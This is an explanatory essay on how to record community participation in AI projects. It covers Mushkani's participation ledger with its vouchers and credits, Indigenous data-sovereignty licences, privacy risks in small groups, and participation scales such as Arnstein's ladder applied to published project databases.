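In Mushkani's sample entry, a resident with the pseudonym P12 wrote a prompt for an accessible waterfront park with ramps and varied seating. P12 agreed to the prompt's use in research and design for three years and received 50 Canadian dollars. The entry links to an accessibility test and contains no name, age or information about disability.

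Mushkani sorts the fields by whether an organisation must fill them in and whether their contents could harm someone. These are the examples given for each group:

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Identifier and type of entry; time; role of the person acting; pointer to the contributed item; links to other entries; a code for detecting alterations |
| Optional | Steward's co-signature; explanation; references to minutes; retention schedule; contact for complaints; tags for restrictions on use |
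| Sensitive | Names; raw interview excerpts; demographic details; payment details; locations; details of incidents beyond what people agreed to share |

An organisation can keep sensitive material in a separate store with restricted access. The ledger then holds only a hash of each file, which is a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its code changes, so an auditor with permission to open the store can check the file against the code in the ledger.

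The paper's written standard requires every contribution to have tags for restrictions on use, but its grouped list makes those tags optional. An organisation adopting the ledger would have to decide which rule to follow, because a ban on training would have little effect if developers could leave its field blank.

Recruitment also gets little space, though Mushkani intends the standard to cover it. The only relevant field listed for a contribution is optional information about contributors' backgrounds, which readers could use to judge who is missing. There would be no obvious place for the department's newsletter notice or the email that the second tenants' association never answered. A form like ParticipAIte's would be a useful supplement.

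### The wheelchair-path example

Mushkani's main example is hypothetical, but it resembles a real workshop in Montréal described in *WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025). There, 14 residents worked with architects and AI specialists to generate images of streets and parks. The image model handled accessibility badly. One participant recalled that the group typed "wheelchair-friendly benches" but "the image just created random wheelchairs everywhere". The model seldom adjusted the slope of a ramp or the space around a bench.

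The ledger example goes as follows:

1. Participants in a consultation notice that images of a waterfront promenade omit continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. A facilitator, acting as steward, records their prompt, a short explanation, and the terms of consent and payment.
2. Developers rewrite a shared prompt template and add a rule that images must include visible ramps and continuous paths.
3. They link this change to a test, which consists of a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants defined.
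4. The first version of the model passes, and the organisation switches on image generation for its consultations.
5. A later version fails the same test.
6. The steward issues a voucher that pauses image generation until the developers have fixed the problem and the model passes again.
7. After the fix, the people who contributed the test receive credit for catching the fault, without having to reveal their names.

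Software developers routinely rerun old tests on new versions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), for instance, recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change substantially. With the ledger, residents also help decide what counts as a failure, and a failure can have consequences for the organisation.

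Judging whether an image passes may be difficult. The developers' rule requires visible ramps, and a model could satisfy it with a ramp too steep to use, which is much the same mistake that the WeDesign participants noticed. Developers working alone might miss this problem when writing a scoring guide, but people who use wheelchairs would probably catch it.

Image models produce different pictures from the same prompt, so one good picture proves little. Mushkani and colleagues recommend logging the prompt, the settings and the seed (the number that fixes the random starting point) for every image. An auditor could then recreate the images behind a result instead of relying on the organisation's account of them.

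Raters may also disagree or have no preference. At a workshop described in *The urban right to AI*, residents made 2,100 judgements comparing the model adjusted with LIVS data to the original. They favoured the adjusted model in 700 cases and the original in 300, but were neutral in the other 1,100, more than half of the total. Whether the adjusted model passes depends on the rule someone chooses for combining these judgements. Mushkani's design sensibly has evaluators record how they combined the ratings, as well as the final decision.

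### Vouchers and credits

A voucher applies to one function of a system, called a "capability", such as generating images for a consultation or summarising what people said there. An authorised steward can use the voucher to request the function, pause it or set conditions. For example, residents might accept a map that scores neighbourhoods for inclusivity on the condition that planners don't use it for major decisions until it passes the residents' tests. Other conditions might require a person to review the outputs or limit how long the organisation keeps them.

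The ledger can't enforce any of this itself. A voucher works only inside an organisation that has agreed to obey it and has the means to do so. The organisation can connect vouchers to the software that releases new versions, so that a failed test blocks the release, or write them into contracts with suppliers. Mushkani offers a template clause that requires a supplier to deliver an up-to-date ledger with every release, including the tests, their results and any active vouchers, and treats failure to do so as a serious breach of contract. The clause is a starting point for discussion, and Mushkani does not suggest that any project in the paper has used it.

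Suppose the housing department bought its repairs model from a company and put this clause in the contract. If the department also agreed to obey the tenants' association's vouchers, the association could hold back a faulty version in that city, but not in another city using the same model. It also could not stop the company from using the tenants' rankings in a different product unless the contract covered that too.

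The word "request" leaves unclear whether a voucher lets the association pause the model or only records that it asked for a pause. The first would give the tenants real power over the model, while the second is little more than a formal complaint. A department could adopt the weaker kind and still truthfully announce that its tenants hold vouchers, so readers of a ledger need to check what happened after each voucher. The entry's status field is supposed to show this.

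The choice of steward matters just as much. Mushkani expects that stewards will often be community organisations or participants' delegates, but in the worked example the steward is a workshop facilitator. If the city employs the facilitator, the city has kept the power to pause its own tool.

Credits address a different problem. A contribution can remain useful long after its author receives a one-off payment. The tenants received £40 per workshop. If the department used their ranking of 200 requests to check every new version of its model for five years, it would get far more from the work than it expected when it set that rate. Under the ledger, the tenants could earn a credit each time the department used the ranking in a scheduled check or found a fault with its help. Credits can go to a whole group, which suits workshops where nobody can separate one person's idea from another's.

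A credit has no fixed value, because each organisation decides whether to convert credits into money or another form of compensation. In principle, credits could be worth nothing, but they would still give the tenants' association some documented evidence if it asked for further payment.

The events that Mushkani suggests for earning credits also favour contributions that developers can reuse, chiefly tests and prompts. A tenant who persuaded the department to drop a bad idea might have saved it more trouble than any test, but would not trigger any of those events.

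### How four urban projects documented participation

Mushkani checked the public documents of four projects with links to Montréal against the evidence standard. "Partial" means the documents mention something without the detail needed to audit or reuse it.

| Project | Purpose | Recruitment | Pay terms | Links from contributions to changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAI, including LIVS | Adjusting an image model to residents' preferences | Reported | Not specified | Partial |
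| EVADIA+ | Turning consultation comments into indicators and advice for planners | Partial | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI-EDI-Space and Street Review | Predicting how residents would rate streets | Reported | Not specified | Partial |
| WeDesign+ | Generating images during consultations | Reported | Reported | Partial |

Mushkani also rated all four as partial for participants' roles and for consent and privacy.

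The LIVS project's recruitment, for example, counts as "reported" because *LIVS* (2025) says that the team contacted 100 community organisations in Montréal. *The urban right to AI* adds that 30 worked with the project, so another team could estimate how many organisations it would need to approach.

The accounts only partly link contributions to changes because they are less specific. The thesis states that the team revised its procedure in response to participants' feedback. It also explains that each comparison of two images used only three of the project's six criteria, because judging all six at once tired people. Participants' experience therefore probably affected the design. A ledger would add who raised the problem and when, which version of the interface contained the fix, and a test of whether people still found it manageable.

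Mushkani took part in at least three of the four projects, having led LIVS and Street Review and been first author of the WeDesign paper. *Artificial Intelligence Alignment for Inclusion (AIAI)*, Mila's web page for the wider project behind LIVS, also lists Mushkani on the team. The criticism is more believable because much of it concerns Mushkani's own work. But Mushkani also wrote the standard and rated the documents against it, and gaps in the documents strengthen the case for the ledger. An independent researcher should repeat the exercise on unrelated projects.

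The four cases are not fully separate either. LIVS and WeDesign both describe a workshop where 24 residents, architects and computer scientists wrote about 440 prompts, almost certainly the same event. Yet Mushkani rates pay terms as "reported" for WeDesign+ and "not specified" for the project that includes LIVS. If the workshop was shared, the same residents received the same payments, and the ratings differ only because the documentation did. The thesis, which came out after the ledger paper, confirms that LIVS participants received compensation.

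Even the one "reported" rating for pay looks generous. Mushkani and colleagues state that residents received honoraria but not how much. Under Mushkani's own definition, that seems to be "partial", which would leave no project with fully reported pay terms.

### Ways to cheat or misuse the ledger

Mushkani discusses several ways people might abuse the ledger. The most likely is probably selective linking, where developers record a change but cite only the contributions that suit them, or none at all. The housing department might link its model to the tenants' praise and leave out their complaints. Mushkani suggests having stewards co-sign changes, or issuing vouchers that block a release until the required links and test results are in place. Either would make omissions harder, but stewards can only object to a missing contribution if they know about it. Mushkani accepts that the ledger cannot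 ensure all relevant participation is recorded.

Organisations might also rewrite old entries after outsiders begin asking questions. The ledger is therefore an append-only log, in which people correct the record by adding entries instead of changing existing ones. Each entry includes a hash of its contents and can include the previous entry's hash, so a later alteration would break the chain. An organisation that controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash and produce a consistent chain. To prevent that, Mushkani suggests signing entries and periodically lodging hashes with an outside service, though both are optional. Lodging hashes externally seems worth making compulsory for public bodies. Even then, the hashes can only reveal changes to entries, so they would not detect an entry that was false when it was added.

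Contributors could collect more credits by submitting dozens of trivial tests or presenting existing work as new. To prevent this, Mushkani proposes capping the number of credits, reviewing a random sample, and rewarding only tests that stay in use over several releases and affect whether a version passes. These rules seem reasonable, but somebody has to judge quality, and a developer in that position could reject the tests most likely to embarrass the company.

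Coercion is harder to address through record-keeping, because an entry can show the terms a person agreed to but not whether they felt free to refuse. People who need the money may agree to broader reuse of their contributions than they would otherwise accept, and tenants may hesitate to refuse a request from the department that handles their repairs. Mushkani proposes that organisations state exactly what each person has agreed to and collect as little information as possible, with community stewards governing the process under transparent rules.

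The final danger is surveillance, because an employer or public agency could use a detailed ledger to find out who had complained. Mushkani's protections include pseudonyms, group-level entries, restricted access to sensitive fields, and keeping the ledger firmly separate from employment and surveillance systems. Pseudonyms offer limited protection in a small workshop. Of the 14 residents at the WeDesign session, at least two had a mobility impairment. If someone listed as P12 complained about wheelchair paths, the organisers could probably guess who it was.

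Protecting participants also makes auditing harder. If auditors can't open the sensitive files, they have to trust whoever can. A similar conflict arises when someone withdraws consent, because an append-only log is meant to keep everything. The organisation could delete the original comment from its separate store and leave only the hash in the ledger, but a model trained on the comment would not change. Mushkani acknowledges these conflicts and leaves each organisation to decide how to handle them and to record its decisions as part of its ledger's set-up.

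### How far Mushkani has tested it

Mushkani wrote a machine-readable schema for the seven entry types and confirmed that representative sample entries fitted it. This shows the format can hold the required information and that a computer can reject an entry with a missing field. It doesn't show that a busy developer would fill in the entries correctly, or that an organisation would honour a voucher.

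The paper outlines further research, beginning with interviews of 8 to 15 people: public officials who manage contracts, community stewards, and engineers who maintain AI systems. Mushkani would use their answers to rate each field as essential, feasible but burdensome, or unrealistic for each group. One question asks which three to five fields they would require if they could have no more. The answers would be valuable because the full ledger is far more work than any of the other formats, and Mushkani recognises that it could make participation more bureaucratic or lead organisations to fill in fields without sharing power.

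For a later trial, Mushkani proposes measuring how many contributions have complete links, whether vouchers hold back releases, and whether an independent reviewer can trace a contribution to a change and repeat the test within a set time. The trial would also include deliberate attempts to omit contributions or collect undeserved credits.

The paper reports no long-term use of the ledger in a public body, and no organisation appears to have adopted it since. Mushkani does not cite it in the atlas paper of June 2026. The July thesis has no chapter on the ledger, though it includes a table about who can pause a city's AI project at various checkpoints. A public body could start much smaller, for example with one complaint from residents, one test, and a written promise to suspend the system if it fails the test.

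## Leaving communities in control of what is recorded

Most of the formats described above let a project team or curator decide what to write about participants. But a participation record is itself data about people, and collecting it without their say repeats the problem that participation is supposed to solve. Mushkani acknowledges in the atlas paper that a repository can become extractive if it documents communities without letting them interpret, correct and govern the records.

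Participants also bear most of the risk if a record reveals who complained, while the person who wrote it loses nothing. Even a flattering entry can do harm. If it explains how a trusted neighbour persuaded wary tenants to attend, a company looking for cheap training data can learn from it whom to approach.

Asking each participant for consent doesn't fully solve this, because a record can expose people who never took part. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, points out that individual data rights offer limited protection when technology companies can make inferences about whole groups. For example, fourteen tenants might agree to publish that most of their estate is behind on rent, which would also expose several hundred neighbours who hadn't agreed.

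There is therefore a good case for letting the people a record describes decide what it contains, who can read it and whether it exists at all. A group might reasonably prefer no record if revealing even that it had met a government department could endanger its members.

### The CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have developed this argument in the most detail. According to *IKTRACE* (2026), the Global Indigenous Data Alliance created the CARE principles in 2019 to address gaps in existing data standards. The best known of those standards is FAIR, under which researchers make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) explains that CARE builds on FAIR and on the work of Indigenous-led networks. FAIR makes data easier to reuse, and CARE adds conditions about who benefits and who decides:

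- **Collective benefit:** people design data systems so that Indigenous peoples can benefit from the data.
- **Authority to control:** institutions recognise Indigenous peoples' rights and interests in their data, and their power to control it.
- **Responsibility:** anyone who works with the data reports how they are using it to support Indigenous peoples' self-determination and collective benefit.
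- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing are the main concern at every stage.

CARE's responsibility principle creates a duty to report, so following CARE does not mean preferring secrecy. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) compares CARE with Australian and Māori principles and lists evidence of individual and collective benefits among their shared concerns. A community that followed CARE might insist on a field for benefits delivered but refuse to publish its members' names.

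The CARE principles rest on Indigenous peoples' collective rights, which a United Nations declaration upholds. A tenants' association can't claim control on that basis, although its members can still argue for it because of the risks they run. The housing department would mislead people if it announced that it had followed CARE just because it had let some tenants check a web page.

### Te Hiku Media's licence

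Te Hiku Media, the organisation behind the Māori recordings mentioned at the start, is a charity that tribes in the far north of New Zealand set up more than 30 years ago. It builds its own language tools, including a pronunciation app called Rongo, and releases them under "Kaitiakitanga" licences. A kaitiaki is roughly a guardian, although Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* notes that the word has no exact English translation.

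Rongo processes recordings on the user's device, and Te Hiku Media receives only what the user chooses to share. When a user shares a recording, Te Hiku Media becomes its kaitiaki (guardian). Under the app's licence, Te Hiku Media may use the recording to improve its speech models or for Māori-led research. The purpose must fit tikanga (Māori customs and protocols) and help revitalise, preserve or promote the language.

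Outside developers who want to use the speech tools behind Rongo must sign a legally binding agreement. Kukutai explains that the agreement forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori language data. Any data that developers process with the tools remains under the control of its own kaitiaki.

The licence also covers the scores that Rongo gives a user's pronunciation. These scores are the closest equivalent to a participation record because they describe a contribution. Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of both the recording and the scores. Similarly, whoever controls the tenants' ranking of 200 repair requests could also control the notes about who did the ranking.

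Te Hiku Media refuses to make its tools fully open because many Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public goods. In *Kaitiaki*, Jones, Mahelona and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to argue against open Indigenous data. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) argue that bias, surveillance and inaccurate data are less likely when a language's own community leads the work. Te Hiku Media's staff wrote both papers, so the papers are better evidence of its reasoning than of how its approach compares with others.

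This kind of control has drawbacks. Somebody has to consider each request, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* gives priority to Indigenous communities and to those who support their languages and cultures. A signed agreement binds only those who sign it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy.

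Māori also disagree about the right terms. Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five alternative licences based on Te Hiku Media's original, arguing that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have typically ignored traditional Māori models of property.

A community can still state its wishes about records that somebody else holds. Kukutai describes Traditional Knowledge labels, digital tags that communities use to explain where material came from and how others should treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have attached these labels to recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, but well-meaning institutions can use them as guidance. An atlas of AI projects could carry similar labels, such as "contact the association before approaching any member".

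### Categories that hide participation

Control over who reads a record is of limited use if it has no category for what people did. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued that every classification makes some things visible and others invisible, and that people soon forget that anyone chose the categories. One of their examples, a standard list of nursing tasks, helped nurses get recognition for work that hospital records had ignored, but also made them easier to monitor. Mushkani cites the book when warning that the atlas's schema could reproduce exclusions.

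Suppose a tenant spent two evenings reassuring neighbours who distrusted the housing department, and then interpreted for an elderly man at the workshop. If the only options in the contribution field are "data", "labels" and "feedback", the record will show that the tenant attended but contributed nothing. A field for the "owner" of a dataset would similarly misdescribe Te Hiku Media, which considers itself a guardian.

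*Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a data company in Bulgaria whose client wanted photographs of faces from five ethnic groups: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The company's founder thought it "very debatable" that these groups could classify people around the world, but the client's categories were not negotiable. Even a complete record using these categories would misdescribe anyone who didn't fit them.

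Involving people in documentation doesn't help much if somebody else has already decided what they will do. Birhane and colleagues make this criticism of the Data Card Playbook, a set of group activities for documenting datasets. The playbook gives participants predefined roles and tasks because its main aim is to improve datasets.

An "other" box would let the record include the tenant who interprets, but software would still count only the fixed options. Participants therefore need a say in which options are listed, as well as in their own entries.

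### Reflexive documentation

Miceli and colleagues propose a different way to describe how people made a dataset. They spent several weeks at each of two companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, that collect and label images for clients, and drew on 30 interviews. They recommend "reflexive" documentation, in which everyone involved examines the relationships and assumptions that shaped the data. Following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, they want people to examine:

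- **their social positions**, such as whether a refugee paid by the image could question a client's engineer;
- **their field's assumptions**, such as the idea that a photograph shows somebody's race;
- **their own part in the work**, because people who call data "raw" tend to forget that somebody chose and shaped it.

A reflexive account of the housing project might record that tenants were criticising the department while waiting for it to fix their homes, that a manager chaired the workshops, and that nobody there felt able to question whether the city needed a model.

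Miceli and colleagues doubt that fixed checklists can bring out what people take for granted, because people rarely write it down. For example, a datasheet can record that a dataset divides people by race without revealing the assumptions behind the categories. It can list workers' pay without showing whether they could challenge an instruction. Miceli and colleagues consider checklist questions necessary but insufficient. They also worry that if the law merely required documentation, companies would treat it as an administrative exercise.

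Fieldwork at the Argentine company shows how a record can be used against the people in it. Staff recorded who was responsible for each mistake, even if the team had fixed it before the client noticed.

Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Documenting Data Production Processes*, then held five workshops where data workers helped to redesign such documents. In one exercise, clients of the Bulgarian company imagined what data workers needed to know and wrote questions about the types of label, difficult cases and precision. The workers themselves, in Syria, added questions the clients had missed about how much they would earn and whether the material could harm them or the people it showed. A checklist written by the clients would probably have left out both subjects.

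Reflexive accounts take considerable effort. The organisers of *World Wide Dishes*, a dataset about food from different countries, kept notes during development, and nine of them wrote structured reflections four months after data collection ended, according to *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025). Such accounts are also hard to compare. A department could write a thoughtful page about power and still refuse its tenants an appeals process.

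### Protecting one person in a small group

Candid accounts are most dangerous to the speaker when few people took part. Suppose a caseworker at the housing project's September workshop revealed that managers had told staff to close complaints about damp without a visit. The record omits the speaker's name but gives a role, a place and a date: "caseworker, north district, 12 September". The table shows how many of the project's 17 participants fit each description.

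| Description | Participants who fit |
|---|---|
| Attended on 12 September | 11 |
| From the north district | 8 |
| Caseworker | 3 |
| Caseworker from the north district | 2 |
| Caseworker from the north district who attended on 12 September | 1 |

A manager with a staff rota could quickly identify the speaker. Privacy researchers call a table *k*-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it fits at least *k* people. Here *k* is 1. Removing the date would raise it to 2 for this entry, but the manager could still punish both caseworkers.

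There are several ways to protect the speaker, each with a cost.

| Measure | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation: "a participant on 12 September" | Hides the speaker among 11 people | Readers can't tell that the claim came from a member of staff, who would know |
| Pseudonym: "P9" | Hides the name, while letting readers follow one person's contributions | The role, place and date still identify the speaker, and every further entry for P9 adds clues |
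| Restricted access | Keeps the full entry from the public and the department | Everyone else must trust whoever can read it |
| Withdrawal | Removes the entry from future versions | The evidence disappears, old copies may survive, and the gap may reveal who objected |

Readers can also match details across documents. Miceli and colleagues call the Argentine company "Emérita" in a 2021 paper and "Alamo" in a 2022 paper. Both papers quote Nati, a "continuous improvement analyst" in Buenos Aires, so the two names almost certainly refer to the same company. This match is probably harmless, but somebody could use the same method to connect a tenant in a datasheet with a complaint in an atlas.

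Hiding individuals' identities doesn't necessarily protect their group. *Just because we can, does it mean we should?* (Boey, Campbell-Meier and colleagues, 2025) discusses Māori concerns about a New Zealand government database that links information about people without identifying them. In the housing example, a record that mentions only "tenants on the north estate" might still give the whole estate a bad reputation.

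Privacy and audit conflict because an auditor needs the same details that expose the caseworker. Restricted access is probably the best compromise. The public entry would record only that a participant had reported complaints being closed without a visit. A steward outside the department, such as the caseworker's union, would hold the full entry, much as the ledger keeps sensitive fields in a separate store. An auditor acceptable to both sides could read the full entry and publish a finding on whether it supported the public version. If the caseworker trusted nobody with the full entry, the steward should not keep one, and the public would have to accept that nobody could check the claim.

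### The case for common fields

Advocates of common standards can reply that flexibility also helps organisations with something to hide. A project could leave out pay by claiming that its context was unusual, or leave out complaints by citing privacy, and readers would struggle to tell a good reason from an excuse.

Miceli and colleagues found that confidentiality kept information in project documents from the data workers whose labour those documents described. At the Bulgarian company, management and clients could see records of past projects, but data workers could not, because the company considered some of the information confidential or sensitive. At the Argentine company, workers asked for complete versions of project documents, and managers replied that clients often wanted them restricted.

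Mushkani's minimum record partly addresses this problem because it identifies participants only as groups or organisations. Most projects could provide that information without exposing any individual, and could still use the atlas's redaction channel for anything sensitive.

The argument for common fields is convincing for information about an organisation's own conduct, but much weaker for information about participants. The housing department's promises, payments and decisions are not its tenants' private information, and thousands of tenants who never attended a workshop have an interest in them. The workers at Miceli and colleagues' workshops made a similar distinction. They wanted documents to state how much workers were paid and what the work was for, but not what each person had earned.

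A common schema could therefore require a reason for every empty field, such as "unknown", "none", "withheld by the organisation" or "withheld at participants' request". A steward should confirm the last reason, or the department could use it to hide a failure to send its yearly report. A group that wants no record at all is harder to accommodate. The department could leave the group out of the record, as it might for someone who had refused to take part, and still publish its own decisions about the model.

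Common fields can also come from the communities they describe. IEEE, a large professional body for engineers, published the *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (2025), which sets out shared parameters for recording where such data comes from, including information that helps Indigenous peoples govern its future use. Stephanie Russo Carroll, an expert on Indigenous data sovereignty and first author of a 2020 paper on CARE, led the work, according to the University of Arizona's *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard*. The standard covers the origin of data, not participation in projects, but participants could help choose the fields of a participation record in the same way.

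### Who should write the entry

A project team member knows things nobody else saw, such as what managers said when they rejected the appeals process. But the same person has a reason to make the project look good, and may not know what participants thought of it.

Curators have less at stake and can apply the same definitions to a hundred projects. But they mostly depend on documents that project teams wrote, and they may not notice when their categories leave something out.

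A steward is usually better placed to describe what a community contributed and what should stay private. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes a union helping to produce the record. Members of a union of African content moderators worked with PersonalData.IO for seven months to map the companies behind their work. They supplied information from their own experience, discussed the map together and helped write the consent form and data management plan. The two organisations also agreed how to divide the budget, which matters because a steward's time usually has to be paid for.

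Miceli's *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* describes a project with a similar aim. The project tries to put research in the hands of the people researchers usually write about.

Stewards have their own interests, though. A tenants' association that hopes for a grant may soften its criticism of the department, and its chair may leave members who disagreed out of the record. The steward may also not know why the department made a decision. Some projects will need several stewards. The labels Kukutai describes include one for material in which more than one community has rights.

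The department and the association could instead each write their own account. The department might write that it had "consulted tenants about appeals", and the association that it had asked for an appeals process and the department had refused. A single agreed account would probably hide this disagreement. But separate accounts take more work, and readers may have no way to tell which is right.

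Dividing the entry by subject would probably work best. The department would write about its decisions, payments and promises, because it should answer for them. The association would describe what tenants contributed, and would decide with the people concerned what to publish about them. Each could comment on the other's part but not change it, and the project's budget would pay for the association's time. If a project has no steward, a team member could write a draft and pay a few participants to check it before publication.

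## Whether very different projects can be described in the same terms

Even if the housing department and its tenants' association share the writing of a record, they still have to use words such as "consulted" in the same way. Agreeing on terms gets harder when the same database also covers a volunteer translation community, an online survey with millions of answers and a health data cooperative. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to solve a similar problem with general scales of participation. These scales are useful for debating a single project, but they have worked badly as a database field. Plain facts about what participants could decide are probably easier to compare.

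### The ladder, the cube and the four levels

The best-known scale comes from *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the outcome. Arnstein had been an adviser on citizen participation at the US housing department and drew examples from federal programmes such as urban renewal.

| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
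| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats where decisions are made |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate with officials and can make trade-offs |
| 5. Placation | Citizens may advise, but officials decide |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions without promising to use them |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell citizens what they plan, often too late to change it |
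| 2. Therapy | Officials treat citizens' attitudes as the problem |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put citizens on powerless committees to win their support |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. One example of informing was a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six small playgrounds. The city proposed four for a white district and two for a Black one. When Black representatives pointed this out, an official replied with a long technical explanation about costs, and the meeting endorsed the plan. Someone filling in a participation record could truthfully write that elected residents had discussed and approved the plan.

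Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder might really have 150 rungs, and that some features could appear on any of them. For instance, an agency might hire local people for their skills or to keep them quiet, so a field that records only the hiring isn't enough to place a project on the ladder.

Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, called the ladder "obsolete and defective" as a tool for analysis, partly because it mixes a measure of power with approval of that power. Sometimes an advisory role suits the public better than full control. Fung's alternative, the "democracy cube", has three separate dimensions:

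- **Who takes part.** The options run from expert officials and elected politicians, through paid representatives of interest groups and unpaid volunteers who speak for others, to randomly selected citizens, open meetings with targeted recruitment, meetings open to all and the public at large.
- **How they communicate and decide.** People may listen, express preferences or develop new ones. If the group has to reach a decision, it may bargain and vote, deliberate, or leave the matter to technical experts.
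- **How much authority they have.** Participants may gain only personal benefits, influence public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them or decide directly.

Fung's cube can distinguish a large open meeting with no power from a small committee with a lot of power. Fung notes that a real decision often occupies several points in the cube, because a hearing, a negotiation and an expert's ruling may all contribute to it.

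*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on nine traditions of participation, including Arnstein's and Fung's work, to make a four-level scale for AI. The table applies these levels to hypothetical versions of the housing project.

| Level | What participants do | Housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Express preferences, for example by ranking options | Tenants rank the department's repair categories |
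| Include | Discuss options that somebody else has set | Tenants debate which existing category suits damp |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Tenants and data scientists draft new sorting rules together |
| Own | Shape the process as well as its outcome | Tenants decide whether the city needs a model and how to run the workshops |

Delgado and colleagues meant the scale to describe projects and did not assume that every project should aim for ownership. They looked separately at why each project in 80 research papers wanted participation, what participants could change, who took part and in what form, rather than giving each project a single level.

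The answers can differ greatly within one project. Participants helped to shape the user interface in all 80 projects, but they could affect technical choices about the model, such as which features it used, in only eight. Project leads chose the participants in 74 projects.

### Applying the levels to 37 projects

Kim and colleagues used the four levels to code the 37 projects behind ParticipAIte. They coded each project by how much power participants had overall, without separating the four questions. They added an "other" category for projects that lacked documentation or did not fit the scale.

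| Code | Projects listed |
|---|---|
| Own | 10 |
| Collaborate | 11 |
| Include | 16 |
| Consult | 9 |
| Other | 8 |

The numbers add up to 54 rather than 37 because 13 projects appear under more than one code. Three of the eight projects under "other" appear nowhere else: ImageNet, a drone system for spotting poachers, and an algorithm for selecting members of citizens' assemblies. Only 21 of the 37 projects have one of the four levels as their only code.

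The "other" code covers both papers that omit what participants could decide and papers that report it clearly but don't fit the scale, which makes the result harder to interpret. Better reporting would fix the omissions, but the poor fit requires a change to the schema. Separate codes would have shown how often each happened.

The most awkward case is Calacci and Pentland's audit of the algorithms that manage workers, which appears under "own", "collaborate", "include" and "other". Kim and colleagues don't explain the four codes, but they classify the workers involved as users of the audit's tools, creators of its data and people affected by the algorithms' decisions. They also mention that the project recruited key organisers. Organisers who helped to direct the audit would have had far more control than workers who only sent in their data, so several levels could be accurate at once.

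A project's level of participation can also change over time. One project that mapped pavements for pedestrian navigation planned to gradually transfer responsibility for its data from the organisers to the participants. Its level might be "consult" in the first year and "own" in the fifth, so recording an average of the two would be wrong throughout.

Some projects have no clear division between the people who consult and the people they consult. Kim and colleagues coded Masakhane as "own", which seems right, but the scale assumes that somebody else could have kept control, and Masakhane's members were themselves the researchers.

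A project's code may also depend on which document the coder reads. Kim and colleagues list the birdwatching project eBird under "collaborate", citing a 2011 paper, and under "include", citing a 2012 paper. They may have meant to give it both codes, but two coders who each read only one of the papers could easily have chosen different levels.

Projects also use the same terms to mean different things. According to Delgado and colleagues, co-design resembles participatory design but usually lacks its political aims and focuses more on a particular product. Many teams use the terms more loosely. One practitioner told the researchers, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". A database that copies each project's own label, such as "co-design", could therefore list a two-hour session and a three-year partnership under the same term.

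### Separating work from decisions

*Participatory to what end?* (Fassbender and Henderson, 2024) reviews 27 data projects, including health databases, environmental research, online encyclopaedias and activist campaigns. The projects are described in 21 papers selected from 1,642 search results. Fassbender and Henderson note that the field has no agreed definition of participation. They counted any deliberate inclusion of outsiders in a project's data work, which is much broader than the atlas's requirement that participants can influence decisions.

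The 27 projects fall into three types, depending on whether participants do the work, make the rules or both:

- **Mainly work.** Participants collect or process data but have little say over the project. In one example, members of the public sent in information about killings by US police, and a single journalist ran the project.
- **Mainly governance.** Participants help to decide how a project uses or shares data, but handle little of it themselves. These are mostly health databases, including a cooperative whose members vote on requests for access.
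- **Both.** Participants do the work and help to run the project, as in a campaign that measured air pollution and made its decisions democratically.

These types are more informative than a single ladder because they don't treat unpaid work as a weak form of power. A volunteer who classifies 5,000 photographs and a patient who sits on an access committee both give a project something valuable, but readers would have different questions about them. Readers might mainly ask whether the volunteer was exploited, whereas for the patient they might ask who chose the committee and whether the institution still accepts responsibility for the committee's decisions.

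More governance by participants isn't always better, either. One of the projects, a database of chemical hazards in building materials, limits outsiders' control to prevent lobbying. On Arnstein's ladder this would look like a failing. A record could instead state the restriction and the reason for it.

The review placed projects on a modified version of Fung's cube, which exposed two practical problems. Some cases fell between categories and needed half-points. If a paper did not mention participation in governance, the project scored zero, even though such participation might have existed. A database that did this would make poor reporting look like evidence that participants had no power, so it needs separate values for "not documented" and "none".

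Fassbender and Henderson also sorted the projects' motives into promoting values such as trust, making a project work better, and saving money or effort. A project could have several motives, but none of the 27 combined promoting values with saving money or effort. These two motives may really conflict, or authors may be reluctant to admit that participation saved money or effort as well as being fair. A field for motives would be useful, provided readers remember that it records only what organisers were willing to write.

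### Masakhane and the Moral Machine in the same fields

The translation project in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) is a good test because it differs from the Moral Machine in almost every way. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) describes an online "serious game" in which players decided what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid an accident. The characters at risk included athletes and homeless people. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

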